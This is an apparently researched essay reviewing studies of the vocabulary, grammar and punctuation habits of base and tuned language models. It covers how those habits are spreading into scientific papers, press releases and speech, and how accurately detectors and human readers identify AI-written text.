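"Do LLMs write like humans?" (Reinhart et al., 2025) compares human and model writing on 66 features of grammar and vocabulary that the linguist Douglas Biber uses to distinguish genres. GPT-4o used present participial clauses 5.3 times as often as people did, including two in the sentence "Bryan, leaning on his agility, dances around the ring, evading Show's heavy blows." It used nominalisations, nouns such as "development" that derive from verbs or adjectives, 2.1 times as often as people, and passives that don't name an agent about half as often. The tuned Llama 3 models also overused participial clauses and nominalisations, while the base versions stayed much closer to human rates.

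Vocabulary shows the same contrast. GPT-4o used "camaraderie" 162 times as often as people did and "tapestry" 155 times as often, and "tapestry" appeared in 23% of its outputs. The tuned Llama 3 70B used "unease" 63 times as often as people did. The words that base models overused most look like accidents. For example, Llama 3 8B used "Deborah" 52 times as often as people did, largely because one document repeated the name 308 times.

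Text from base models still differed from human text. A simple statistical classifier using the 66 features could tell base Llama text from human text about 75% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. For the tuned models and GPT-4o, accuracy was typically 93% to 98%.

Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, ran a similar test on 16 models and a corpus of British English. They combined Biber's features into six dimensions, one of which runs from involved, conversational language to dense, informational prose. Human authors also drift along these dimensions within a text, so Milička and colleagues used that drift as a yardstick. If $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the positions of the first and second parts of a human text on dimension $d$, and $v_m$ is the position of the model's continuation, the model's score is

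$$b_d = \frac{\text{mean}(v_2 - v_m)}{\text{SE}(v_2 - v_1)}$$

where SE is a standard error. A score near zero means that the model's continuations have the same average position as the human ones.

The 405-billion-parameter base version of Llama 3.1 came closest to human text. Its overall shift was comparable to the difference between the two parts of the human texts. An older OpenAI base model, davinci-002, also did well, especially on a dimension where most tuned models were far more explicit than people about what they were referring to. Milička and colleagues describe davinci-002 as the last model not trained on other models' output, and they can't rule out such training for Llama 3.1. If Llama's pretraining data did include chatbot text, the model still came closest to people on these broad measures.

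Some of the changes depended on genre. Milička and colleagues compared the chat version of GPT-3.5 Turbo with a version that continues text. The text-continuation version isn't a true base model, because OpenAI had also used RLHF on it. On the first two dimensions, fiction changed a lot between the versions, while press and academic writing hardly changed. A test that used only essays would have missed most of this change.

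Instructions can also change a model's style without any retraining. With ChatGPT's long default instructions, GPT-3.5 Turbo's style was closer to that of GPT-4 and GPT-4o than to its own style under a short request to continue the text. This complicates any comparison of base and tuned models, because tuned models usually need to be told to continue a text. Milička and colleagues told the tuned models to continue the text and to write at least 5,000 words, but gave the base models no instructions.

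*More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (2026) compares text from two generations of models with *New York Times* articles. The newer, tuned models varied less in grammar and especially in vocabulary than the older, untuned ones, while the newspaper's language changed little. But the two generations differ in both age and tuning, so the comparison can't show which caused the loss of variety.

### Overlap with text from before 2023

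Comparing exact wording with a large corpus avoids the need to choose features in advance. Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, took 100 human openings in each of five genres and compared the authors' continuations with those of base and tuned models. They kept only machine continuations within 20% of the human length. For each word position $i$ in a text of $N$ words, they found the length $\ell_i$ of the longest run of words starting there that also appears in a corpus $C$ of mostly pre-2023 text. The overlap density is the average of these lengths:

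$$\rho_C = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell_i$$

| Genre | People | Base models | Tuned models | Fall from base to tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific abstracts | 12.22 | 8.82 | 6.25 | 29% |
| News articles | 11.74 | 7.78 | 5.34 | 31% |
| College essays | 10.73 | 5.70 | 4.87 | 15% |
| Fiction | 10.27 | 6.76 | 5.16 | 24% |
| Opinion pieces | 6.11 | 5.11 | 4.78 | 6% |

The human scores are partly an artefact of overlap between the human texts and the corpus. The corpus includes the website that supplied the college essays, the Reddit archive that covers the stories, and the collection behind the scientific abstracts. Some of the human texts may therefore match copies of themselves, and long matches weigh heavily in this measure. A 100-word passage that appears in full in the corpus scores 100 at its first word, 99 at its second and so on, for an average of 50.5. The human score is only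 slightly higher than the others for opinion pieces, which have no such close source in the corpus.

The gap between base and tuned models is more informative because neither wrote any of the text in the corpus. Tuned models had less overlap in every genre, although base models may have scored higher partly because they recited memorised text.

Anand and colleagues also ran the continuations through commercial detectors. Pangram flagged 9.2% of base outputs and 98.5% of tuned outputs as AI-written, and GPTZero flagged 2.9% and 84.5%. Whatever the detectors' overall reliability, gaps this large show that software can recognise differences between the two kinds of text. The low rates for base outputs don't show that base models write like people, since a detector designed to catch chatbots may not recognise a base model's faults.

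The base and tuned models also received different prompts. A base model saw the raw human opening, sometimes after a line such as "The following is a short story." A tuned model saw a chat message that asked for, say, a news article about a given event and specified its first words. Part of the gap could therefore come from the prompt rather than the tuning. To check this, Anand and colleagues gave both versions of three models the same raw text. The tuned versions' detection rates were still higher, by 50.7 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B, 30.8 for Qwen2.5 7B and 89.9 for Gemma 2 9B. Prompt format explains some of the difference in detection, but a large gap remains when both versions get the same prompt. The check didn't cover overlap with the corpus.

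In a further experiment, Anand and colleagues altered the internal activity of tuned models and found that detectors then flagged text from most of these models less often.

*AI as Humanity's Salieri* (2024), an earlier study, seems to contradict the result on overlap. It reports that its "creativity index", a measure of originality, fell by 30.1% after RLHF when only verbatim matches counted. A lower index means more overlap with existing text, so in this study tuning brought the models' wording closer to that of the web.

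The two measures can rank the same texts differently. For each length from five to eleven words, *ParaPO* (2025) finds the share of a text's runs that don't appear in the reference corpus, and it defines the index as the average of the seven shares. Suppose one 100-word text contains a 40-word passage from the corpus and otherwise matches it only four words at a time, while a second text matches it seven words at a time throughout. The overlap density is about 11 for the first text and 7 for the second. But on average 35% of the first text's runs appear in the corpus, compared with 43% of the second's, so the second text scores as less original on the index.

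Both results would follow if tuned models recite fewer long passages but use more short stock phrases. Nobody has tested this explanation, and the studies also used different models.

### Large ratios against a mixed corpus

Unlike the other papers, *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* (Mahapatra, 2026) concludes that tuning is not the cause of the "AI voice". The paper compares 13 models, five of them base models, on 24 features. Each model wrote 1,000 texts from 15 prompts, and Mahapatra calculated each feature's amplification ratio against a sample of pretraining text.

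| Feature | Average ratio | Highest ratio | Model with the highest ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markdown headers | 169 | 2,097 | OLMo 2 1B, tuned |
| "In conclusion" | 50 | 248 | OLMo 2 1B, tuned |
| "Delve into" | 37 | 178 | Llama 3.1 8B, base |
| Bullet points | 31 | 139 | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
| Numbered lists | 19 | 52 | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
| Em dashes | 0.184 | 1.29 | GPT-4o Mini |
| Semicolons | 0.032 | 0.115 | OLMo 2 1B, base |

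The ratio for headers depends almost entirely on the choice of corpus. Mahapatra compared the two OLMo models with a corpus called Dolma and the others with one called the Pile. Markdown headers make up 0.000042% of tokens in the Dolma sample, or about a dozen headers if the sample has 30 million tokens, as the Pile sample does. They are about 800 times as common in the Pile, at 0.034%. The tuned OLMo model's rate was about 0.088%, which is 2,097 times the Dolma figure but only 2.6 times the Pile figure. Including that model raises the average ratio from about 8 for the other 12 models to 169 for all 13.

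Headings are not that rare in human writing. Most web pages display them as large type, so a search for the markdown symbol "#" in the extracted text won't find them.

Semicolons have the opposite problem, because the Pile includes a great deal of computer code, and many programming languages end each statement with a semicolon. The Pile's semicolon rate is six times Dolma's, and a person writing an essay would probably also fall far below it. The em dash figure is low partly because ten of the 13 models are open models, several of them Llamas. Even so, GPT-4o Mini's em dash rate here is several times lower than the rate Freeburg found for the same model, and the difference remains unexplained.

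All 15 prompts ask for expository essays, on subjects such as remote work and renewable energy. "In conclusion" is rare in a corpus that mixes code, forum posts and product pages, but not in essays. Mahapatra attributes the ratios mainly to this context shift, and partly to features that reinforce themselves, since a text with one header is likely to have more. Mahapatra acknowledges that the paper doesn't test either cause directly. Human essays on the same 15 subjects would show how much of each ratio is due to genre.

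### Why four pairs don't show that tuning has no effect

Mahapatra's claim about tuning rests on four pairs of base and tuned models. The table gives the average ratio across features.

| Model pair | Base | Tuned | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 8.08 | 104.60 | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.97 | 10.87 | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.39 | 10.64 | 0.89 |
| Mistral 7B | 2.94 | 6.98 | 0.46 |

A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if tuning had no effect. A high p-value means the data are compatible with no effect, but they may be equally compatible with a large one. For example, the average for Llama 3.2 3B rose by 6.9, with a p-value of 0.26. If that p-value comes from an ordinary t-test, the standard error is about 6, and the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from about −5 to +19. At the upper end, the tuned model's average would be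 nearly six times the base model's.

The intervals are so wide because the features' ratios range from near zero to over 2,000, so one feature can determine a model's average. In the base Llama 3.1 8B, "delve into" accounts for about 60% of the total. Without that phrase, the base average drops to about 5.2, while the tuned average would be at least 7.3. This is the only one of the four pairs in which the average appeared to fall after tuning, and removing the phrase turns that fall into a rise of at least 40%. The phrase's high ratio in the base model may also be due to just a few repetitive outputs, as with "Deborah".

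Counting pairs instead of features wouldn't settle the question either. Even if all four averages had risen, the probability of four changes in the same direction by chance would be 2 in 16, or 0.125, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The Mistral pair is also mismatched, since it combines version 0.3 of the base model with version 0.2 of the tuned one.

To show that tuning makes little difference, a researcher would first decide how large a change is negligible, say 20% in either direction. The whole confidence interval would then have to lie within that range. Mahapatra's intervals would be far too wide, and three of the four averages more than doubled.

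### Conventions that differ between developers

If pretraining alone determined how often models use a form, models with largely similar web data should have similar habits. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, compared answers from 18 tuned models to the same 279 prompts. For each feature they calculated

$$N = \frac{D_{\text{random}} - D_{\text{inter}}}{D_{\text{random}} - D_{\text{intra}}}$$

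where $D_{\text{inter}}$ is the average distance between answers from different models, $D_{\text{intra}}$ the distance between answers from the same model, and $D_{\text{random}}$ the distance between answers picked at random across prompts and models. If $N$ is 1, two models differ no more than two answers from one model. If it is 0, they differ as much as random answers.

The mix of parts of speech scored 0.715, so the models' grammar was fairly similar. Stock openings scored 0.115 and stock closings 0.101, so each model had its own. The models' pretraining data differ, but probably not by enough to explain why their openings have so little in common.

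Qiu and colleagues also followed two open models, Olmo 3 and Tülu 3, through tuning. Many differences between the models became pronounced at SFT. Later training widened the differences in headers, openings and closings but narrowed the difference in how densely they used lists. The content of their answers also became more similar, mainly during DPO. The base models are only a rough reference, because they needed three worked examples in the prompt to answer.

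### Separating forms, rates and contexts

A possible reconciliation is that pretraining supplies the forms, while tuning and context shift determine how often they appear. For a single feature, the earlier formula for the amplification ratio can be extended to three factors:

$$\frac{\text{tuned}}{\text{whole corpus}} = \frac{\text{tuned}}{\text{base}} \times \frac{\text{base}}{\text{people, same genre}} \times \frac{\text{people, same genre}}{\text{whole corpus}}$$

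The first factor is the effect of tuning, the second is the base model's deviation from people, and the third is context shift. Reinhart and colleagues measured the first two. Mahapatra measured the product of all three, and also measured the first factor, but too imprecisely to draw a conclusion. Shaib and colleagues checked only whether a pattern is common in the corpus, which does not measure the size of any factor.

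The results are compatible when the factors are separated. If the second factor is close to 1 for Mahapatra's features, as it was for most of Reinhart's, context shift would explain nearly all of the excess in base models, whose average ratios in the four pairs run from about 3 to 12. Tuning would multiply those ratios by another two or three in Llama 3.2 and Mistral. This estimate is rough, because averages of ratios don't multiply as neatly as the ratios for a single feature. No study here has measured all three factors for the same feature in the same model.

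Shaib's and Anand's results don't conflict either, because Shaib's concern patterns of grammar and Anand's concern exact words. "A vibrant tapestry of unspoken camaraderie" has an ordinary grammatical pattern, but few people have written those words in that order. A model that fills common patterns with unusual combinations of words will match the pretraining data in its grammar but not in its wording.

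If the reconciliation is right, different kinds of tuning can also make the same form more common in one model and rarer in another. The em dash is consistent with this. It is frequent in GPT-4.1 and absent from tuned Llama models, although human writing contains plenty of em dashes for both to learn from.

But some features occur at unusual rates even before tuning. All the Llama 3 models that Reinhart and colleagues tested, base and tuned, joined clauses with words like "and" more often than people did, and used softening words such as "barely" less often. GPT-4o did the opposite in both cases. Juzek and colleagues likewise found that base models already overused "suggest" in scientific abstracts. A tuned model may have inherited its unusual rates for these features from its base model.

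## The same habits in published writing since ChatGPT

Researchers need human text to measure a tic against, and they usually choose text from before ChatGPT because anything published since may contain a chatbot's words. Several habits that models acquired in training are now spreading through research papers and political press releases.

### Counting excess words like excess deaths

Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, looked for words that appeared more often than earlier years would predict in 15.1 million PubMed abstracts from 2010 to 2024. They adapted the method from studies of excess deaths during the COVID-19 pandemic. Those studies counted deaths above the number expected from earlier years, and so included victims nobody had diagnosed. Similarly, the word comparison needs no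 examples of machine-written text.

For each word, the observed frequency $p$ is the share of 2024 abstracts that contain it at least once. The expected frequency $q$ extends any rise between 2021 and 2022 for two more years:

$$q = p_{2022} + 2\max(p_{2022} - p_{2021},\, 0)$$

The formula skips 2023 because chatbots might already have influenced that year's abstracts. If a word was becoming rarer, the formula keeps its expected frequency at the 2022 level, which makes any excess smaller.

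The share of abstracts containing the word "potential" was 5.2 percentage points higher than expected ($p - q = 0.052$). If chatbots caused the whole excess, they must have processed at least 5.2% of the year's abstracts, or 78,000 at PubMed's rate of about 1.5 million papers a year. The true number should be higher, because a chatbot can edit an abstract without adding "potential", and some of the abstracts it edited would have contained the word anyway.

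Combining words raises this lower bound. Kobak and colleagues counted abstracts containing at least one of 291 less common style words and found an excess of 13.6 percentage points. For a group of ten common words, including "crucial" and "insights", the excess was 13.4 points. The researchers therefore concluded that chatbots had processed at least 13.5% of abstracts from 2024. The pandemic also changed medical vocabulary, but mostly by adding topic words such as "remdesivir", whereas nearly all the excess words of 2024 were style words.

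The method can't distinguish authors who used a chatbot from those who had picked up its vocabulary. If many had done so, 13.5% would not be a lower bound on chatbot use, though Kobak and colleagues expect this effect to be much smaller and slower.

### From a lower bound to an estimate

Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, extended the method to 1.19 million full papers. Suppose authors used a model for a share $u$ of papers, and a word occurs in a share $m$ of those papers and a share $q$ of the rest. Then $p = (1-u)q + um$, and since $m$ can't exceed 1,

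$$u = \frac{p-q}{m-q} \;\ge\; \frac{p-q}{1-q}$$

In December 2025, 50% of abstracts contained "these", compared with an expected 33%. The simple excess is 17 percentage points. The new bound is that excess divided by the 67% of abstracts expected not to contain the word, or about 25%.

If the set of words is large enough, nearly every paper written or edited with a model contains at least one of them, so $m$ is close to 1 and Holzwarth and colleagues treat the bound as an estimate. By this estimate, models were used in 68% of abstracts and 89% of full papers from December 2025. The figure for full papers is higher because a paper counts if any section shows signs of a model.

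Such estimates depend on the few papers that contain none of the words. In one of the team's analyses, 95% of all 2025 papers contained at least one, and the estimate of 68% implies that about 84% would have done so without models. If people had picked up enough of the vocabulary to raise that 84% to 90%, the estimate would drop to 50%. Holzwarth and colleagues acknowledge that extrapolating human usage becomes less reliable each year, but they note that over 70% of respondents to a mid-2025 survey reported using models for help with writing.

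The change extends beyond medicine and beyond abstracts. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) reports shifts in the use of just over a thousand words, in both abstracts and main texts, with the strongest effect in computer science and practically none in mathematics.

### Em dashes in preprints and press releases

PubMed is unsuitable for counting em dashes because it preserves typographic punctuation in only about 0.6% of abstracts. Czuma instead checked whether each of 69,632 preprints on medRxiv, a server where health researchers post papers before peer review, had an em dash in its Discussion section. A second study by Czuma, *The em-dash em-beds in Congress*, covers 146,239 press releases from 480 members' offices in the US Congress.

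| Year | Preprints with an em dash in the Discussion | Press releases with an em dash |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 4.0% | – |
| 2021 | 4.6% | 12.9% |
| 2022 | 4.0% | 12.9% |
| 2023 | 4.4% | 13.4% |
| 2024 | 8.0% | 14.7% |
| 2025 | 20.3% | 24.8% |

The share of preprints with an em dash rose from 4.23% before ChatGPT's release to 11.58% afterwards. To test whether dashes were already spreading before the release, Czuma compared preprints from before and after June 2021 and found almost no difference. If a change in how medRxiv converts its files had caused the rise, dashes should have increased everywhere, but in Acknowledgments sections the share rose only from 0.22% to 0.46%.

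The congressional count includes only unspaced dashes, because many releases open with a place name and a spaced dash. Their frequency rose from 0.102 per 1,000 characters in 2021–2022 to 0.158 in 2023–2025, with nearly all of the increase in 2025. Hyphens stayed about as common, so software probably wasn't converting them into dashes. Among the 224 offices present in every year, the rate rose from 0.103 in 2024 to 0.192 in 2025, so new offices alone can't explain the increase.

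New staff in existing offices might explain the increase, since a new Congress began in January 2025. The increase was about the same in both parties, which counts against a purely political cause but doesn't rule out staff turnover. The study also failed a check that Czuma had set in advance. No more than 2% of releases were supposed to have a dash near the start after the software removed the opening lines, but about 5% did. Most of these dashes have spaces and so aren't in the main count, but Czuma calls the interpretation exploratory because of the failed check. The overall increase, a factor of 1.55, only just passed the planned threshold of 1.5, and it would have failed if every year had counted equally.

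Czuma attributes the delay after ChatGPT's release to slow adoption and to better models. Slow adoption can't be the whole explanation, because Holzwarth and colleagues' method finds signs of AI use in about 14% of Discussion sections published in 2023. If those sections had contained em dashes as often as the 2025 preprints that declared AI use (32%), the overall rate for 2023 would have been about 8% instead of 4.4%. The comparison is rough because the two collections differ, but a change in the models' punctuation would explain the gap. Goedecke says that GPT-4o overused em dashes, unlike GPT-3.5.

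### Text that models write and text that they edit

A tic can become more common in published writing because a model drafted the text, because it edited a person's draft, or because people picked up the habit and write that way unaided. Surveys suggest that researchers more commonly use models to edit than to draft. In a 2024 survey of 5,229 researchers that Holzwarth and colleagues cite, 28% reported using a model to edit a paper and 8% to write a first draft.

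A model's editing alone can change a text's vocabulary considerably. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) compares essays that people revised themselves with versions that models revised. It uses Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two texts use the same words in the same proportions. Human revisions mostly scored 0.2 to 0.3 against the first draft, and GPT-5 mini's changes were nearly three times as large. A paper can therefore have a model's vocabulary even though a person worked out the argument and wrote the first draft, and word counts can't distinguish such a paper from one that a model wrote.

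### Do people pick up the habits themselves?

Unscripted speech is better evidence for the third cause, because a speaker can't paste in a chatbot's sentence. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues have since extended *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (2024) to 824,634 podcast episodes that software selected as conversational and spontaneous.

The estimate of how common "delve" would have been without ChatGPT comes from a synthetic control, a weighted average of other words that had followed the same trend before ChatGPT's release and that ChatGPT neither strongly favours nor strongly avoids. In science and technology podcasts, "delve" was about 44% above this estimate 13 to 18 months after the release (95% confidence interval 22% to 63%). In sports podcasts, it was slightly below the estimate. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28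 became more common relative to their controls in the science and technology podcasts.

A smaller study, *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (Anderson, Galpin and Juzek, 2025), found similar but less conclusive evidence. It compared 22.1 million words of science and technology podcasts from before and after 2022. Twenty words associated with AI became about 23% more common on average, while the frequency of their synonyms barely changed. But "realm" and "crucial" became significantly rarer, and "align" may have risen because guests were discussing AI alignment. Anderson and colleagues leave the cause open because many of the words were already becoming more common before ChatGPT.

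Yakura and colleagues also ran an experiment with 496 participants that does establish cause. Each participant played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot secretly instructed to use one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, participants described new pictures aloud with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. Only 15 participants had noticed anything about the chatbot's vocabulary.

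The experiment lasted a few minutes and used words that everyone already knows, so it doesn't show that people pick up a rarer word like "delve" and keep using it for months. Adapting to a model's style may be quite ordinary. *Accommodation Goes Both Ways* (Blevins, 2026) analysed real ChatGPT conversations and found that users adapted to the model's style about as much as people adapt to each other. It is unusual, though, for so many people to talk to the same few models.

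Borrowing seems far too weak to explain most of the change in scientific writing. "Delve" rose to 1.44 times its expected frequency in the podcasts where it spread most, while Kobak and colleagues found "delves" in 28 times as many abstracts as expected. If authors borrowed the word as much as podcast speakers did, borrowing would account for less than 2% of the excess in abstracts. Authors may borrow more readily than speakers, especially from papers in their own field, but their borrowing would have to be many times greater to explain most of the excess.

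### Words and dashes that people now avoid

Some words associated with ChatGPT have since become less common. *Human-LLM Coevolution* (Geng and Trotta, 2025) counted words in the abstracts of 1.29 million papers posted on arXiv from 2018 to 2024. Use of "delve" and "intricate" began to fall in April 2024, just after researchers publicly identified such words as signs of ChatGPT. Use of "significant" and "additionally", which ChatGPT also favours but few readers find suspicious, continued to rise.

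Geng and Trotta infer that authors kept using chatbots but removed the conspicuous words or chose outputs without them. Another explanation is that the models changed, since *Beyond Via* (2026) reports that newer ones have stopped using "delve" and "intricate". GPT-4o came out in May 2024, after the decline had started, so it probably didn't start the decline, though newer models could have prolonged it.

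The podcasts offer some evidence that people deliberately avoided "delve". If they had merely stopped hearing it from chatbots, their use of it should have drifted back to the expected level. In Yakura and colleagues' sample of podcasts on all subjects, it dropped to 35% below that level, though the uncertainty is wide (7% to 57% below).

The evidence about em dashes is only anecdotal. TechRadar's *Did ChatGPT ruin the em dash?* is a journalist's account of almost never using them any more, because accusations of using AI are hard to fight. TechRadar's *Blade Runners of LinkedIn are hunting for replicants* reports that editors and marketers are replacing them with commas and full stops. Newser's *AI Is Stealing Our Em Dashes* reports that an editor told the writer James Shackell to remove all of his because readers would assume AI had written the text.

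No study appears to have measured how many writers have deleted em dashes from their text. In Czuma's count of medRxiv preprints, the share with an em dash in the Discussion was 23.5% in the third quarter of 2025 and 20.9% in early 2026, so the rise had at least paused. Authors may have deleted dashes, models may have produced fewer of them, or both.

### Why a trend doesn't identify an author

Of every 100 abstracts from December 2025, 50 contained "these", and about 33 would have contained it without chatbots. An excess-word count can't show which abstracts make up the difference of about 17, just as an excess-death figure can't show which people would otherwise have lived.

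Combining many marker words gives a better estimate for the whole literature but makes a match in any one paper less informative. In the analysis where 95% of 2025 papers contained at least one marker word, 83% of 2022 papers also contained one, and nearly all of those were written before ChatGPT existed. Among 2022 papers from countries where most people are native English speakers, the figure was 92%.

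Em dashes are rarer but similarly unreliable as a sign of AI use. Among medRxiv preprints from 2025, 32% of those that declared AI use had an em dash in the Discussion, compared with 20% of the others. Some of the other authors probably used AI without declaring it, so the real difference between papers written with and without AI may be larger. But looking for em dashes would still miss most of the preprints that declared AI use.

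### Recent text as a baseline and as training data

Anderson and colleagues use the term "human-authorship indeterminacy" for texts that may or may not be a person's own work. Such texts make a poor baseline because they hide the difference that a researcher wants to measure. Suppose models use a tic $k$ times as often as people, and model-written text makes up a share $u$ of the supposedly human corpus. The measured amplification ratio is then

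$$\frac{k}{(1-u) + uk}$$

If models use a tic 10 times as often as people do ($k = 10$) and half the corpus comes from models, comparing model text with the corpus gives a ratio of 1.8 instead of 10. The ratio can't exceed $1/u$, where $u$ is the models' share of the corpus, no matter how strong the tic is. Here that limit is 2.

The amplification ratio depends heavily on the baseline. As described earlier, "rather than" became seven times as common in NLP papers between 2019 and 2026, so the same rate in a model's text gives a ratio seven times as high against the 2019 papers as against the 2026 ones.

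Avoidance distorts the baseline in the other direction. If people now avoid "delve", a model that uses it at the old human rate will seem to overuse it. Text from before ChatGPT has neither problem, but it becomes less representative of current English every year, so part of the difference between a new model's writing and old text may be ordinary language change.

Published text can also become training data. Suppose that a tenth of a new model's pretraining corpus comes from older models that use a tic ten times as often as people do. The tic's average rate in the corpus is then $0.9 + 0.1 \times 10 = 1.9$ times the human rate, and a base model that reproduced its data faithfully would use the tic at that rate. A researcher comparing base and tuned versions of the new model would then attribute part of the habit to pretraining, even if tuning had created it in the older models.

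Both podcast studies warn of such a loop, but neither measured how much new models learn this way. Developers could try to filter machine-written pages out of their training data, but that might not remove the habits completely, because people may use a model's words even when they write unaided. Yakura and colleagues' results show that people can pick up these words in their speech, though the study didn't test unaided writing.

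## Whether style can show who wrote a text

When a tic spreads through published writing, its frequency can show roughly how many authors used chatbots, but not which ones. Style-based attribution means judging from a text's style whether a person or a model wrote it. Some people look for a single tell, such as an em dash. Others weigh many cues as they read, or use a detector, a program built to distinguish human from AI writing.

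All these methods miss some AI-written texts and wrongly flag some human ones. The false positive rate is the share of human-written texts that a method flags. People often confuse it with the share of flagged texts that are human-written, which can be far higher.

An example with invented rates shows the difference. Suppose a university receives 10,000 essays, of which 1,000 are AI-written. A detector that catches 90% of AI essays and wrongly flags 1% of human ones would flag 900 AI essays and 90 human ones, so about 9% of the essays it flags would be human-written. A tell that appears in 60% of AI essays and 20% of human ones would flag 600 AI essays and 1,800 human ones. Although the tell is three times as common in AI essays, 75% of the essays it flags would be human-written.

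If $\pi$ is the share of texts that are AI-written, $d$ the share of those that the method catches and $f$ its false positive rate, then

$$\text{innocent share of flagged texts} = \frac{(1-\pi)f}{(1-\pi)f + \pi d}$$

The result depends heavily on $\pi$, as the same invented rates show:

| Share of essays that are AI-written | Innocent among those the detector flags | Innocent among those with the tell |
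|---|---|---|
| 1% | 52% | 97% |
| 10% | 9% | 75% |
| 50% | 1% | 25% |

### A single tell

Real tells can be weaker than the invented one. In the 2025 medRxiv preprints, an em dash was only 1.6 times as common in papers that declared AI use as in the others. If a tenth of texts were AI-written, about 85% of the texts flagged by a tell with those rates would be human-written. The true difference may be larger, because some of the other papers may have used AI without declaring it. People also vary widely in how often they use em dashes, and the newest Claude models hardly use them, so a text without em dashes may still be AI-written.

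Several tells together are stronger evidence than one if they are independent. If three independent tells are each three times as common in AI essays as in human ones, the combination is 27 times as common. In the example, requiring all three would cut the share of flagged essays that people wrote from 75% to 25%. In practice, tells also occur together in people's writing. Someone who writes marketing copy may use hooks, lists and groups of three because the genre favours all of them, so the second and third tells add little evidence to the first.

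### A reader weighing many cues

Most readers do little better than chance at identifying AI-written text. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) summarises six experiments in which 4,600 participants judged AI-written self-presentations with 50% to 52% accuracy, and another study in which training raised accuracy only to about 55%. In a study covered by the review *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), 63 university lecturers recognised 57% of AI texts and 64% of human ones.

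*AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) tested five admissions officers at an American master's programme on 100 essays. GPTZero, a commercial detector, had classed half of them as AI-written. The officers' ratings would rank a random AI essay as more likely to be AI-written than a random human one about 70% of the time, although one officer gave nearly every essay the same rating. The reported figures imply that the officers caught about 71% of the AI essays and wrongly suspected about 33% of the others. If a tenth of the essays were AI-written, as in the invented example, roughly four in five of the essays they suspected would be human-written.

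Some readers do much better. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, ran five experiments, each with 30 human-written articles from American newspapers and magazines and 30 AI-written articles with the same titles and subtitles. All were non-fiction under 1,000 words. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1-pro wrote the AI articles, and in two experiments the researchers tried to make the AI articles harder to recognise. Readers judged whether a human or an AI wrote each article, rated their confidence from 1 to 5 and explained their judgement in writing. They received no training or feedback.

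In the first experiment, four readers who didn't use chatbots for writing caught 57% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged about 52% of the human ones. A fifth reader, who edited chatbot text daily, classified almost every article correctly. Russell and colleagues then recruited four more people with backgrounds similar to the fifth reader's. In that experiment, these five "experts" caught an average of 92.7% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged 3.3% of the human ones. Confidence was a poor guide to accuracy, since the non-experts' average confidence rating was 4.03, close to the experts' 4.39.

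The experts' majority vote misclassified only one of the 300 articles, an o1-pro article that it judged to be human-written. It flagged none of the 150 human articles as AI-written, though its true false positive rate could still be as high as about 2%. Individual experts were less reliable, with false positive rates from 1.3% to 12%. One expert caught at least 87% of the AI articles in each of the first three experiments but only 17% in the fourth, which was the first to use o1-pro. In that experiment, the expert relied too heavily on how formal the prose was.

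The explanations show which cues the experts used:

| Cue | Share of explanations | What the experts associated with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 53.1% | Overused words such as "crucial" and "testament" |
| Sentence structure | 35.9% | "Not only … but also", series of exactly three items |
| Grammar and punctuation | 24.8% | Flawless grammar, few dashes or ellipses |
| Originality | 23.7% | Safe content without surprises or humour |
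| Quotations | 22.3% | Speakers who all sound formal and alike |
| Clarity | 19.5% | Too much explanation, irrelevant detail |

These experts took dashes as a sign of human writing, although many people take them as a sign of AI. The experts noticed different signs, which may be why their majority vote did better than most of them did individually. For example, only one picked up on invented names, although "Emily" or "Sarah" appeared in 63% of the GPT-4o articles and 70% of the Claude articles. Vocabulary also misled them. It came up in 31% of the explanations for false positives, typically because a person had used a word such as "delve" or "crucial".

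The study shows that a few people can reliably recognise AI articles, but it doesn't show how many frequent users can, because the researchers chose the later recruits to resemble their best reader. The human articles were professionally edited American journalism. Nobody tested these experts on student essays or on texts by people writing in a second language.

Wikipedia's AI Cleanup guide cites research that heavy users of language models can tell whether a text is AI-written about 90% of the time, and concludes that an expert who tags ten pages has probably falsely accused one editor. That is true if half of the pages the expert checks are AI-written. If only a tenth are, and the expert correctly classifies about 90% of both the AI-written and the human-written pages, about five of the ten accusations will be false. Over the five experiments, Russell's experts individually detected an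 average of 87% of the AI-written texts and wrongly flagged 5.6% of the human-written ones. At those rates, 37% of the essays they flagged in the university example would be human-written.

### What detectors measure and how often they are wrong

Some detectors score how predictable a text is to a language model, on the theory that AI prose is more predictable than human prose. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tested three commercial detectors, GPTZero uses a text's predictability and how much that predictability varies within the text. Pangram and Originality.ai are classifiers, which learn to tell AI writing from human writing using labelled examples. Pangram evidently responds to habits that models acquire in tuning, since Anand and colleagues found that it flagged nearly all text from tuned models but less than a tenth of the text from base models.

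Independent researchers have measured false positives on several kinds of human writing. Epoch AI used pre-2022 passages of about 500 words by 99 well-known authors. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, used pre-2020 texts ranging from novels to restaurant reviews. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, checked abstracts from 2013 to 2015, and Isley and colleagues checked application essays from 2020 to 2022. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) covers web pages from a control period.

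| Test | Human texts | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
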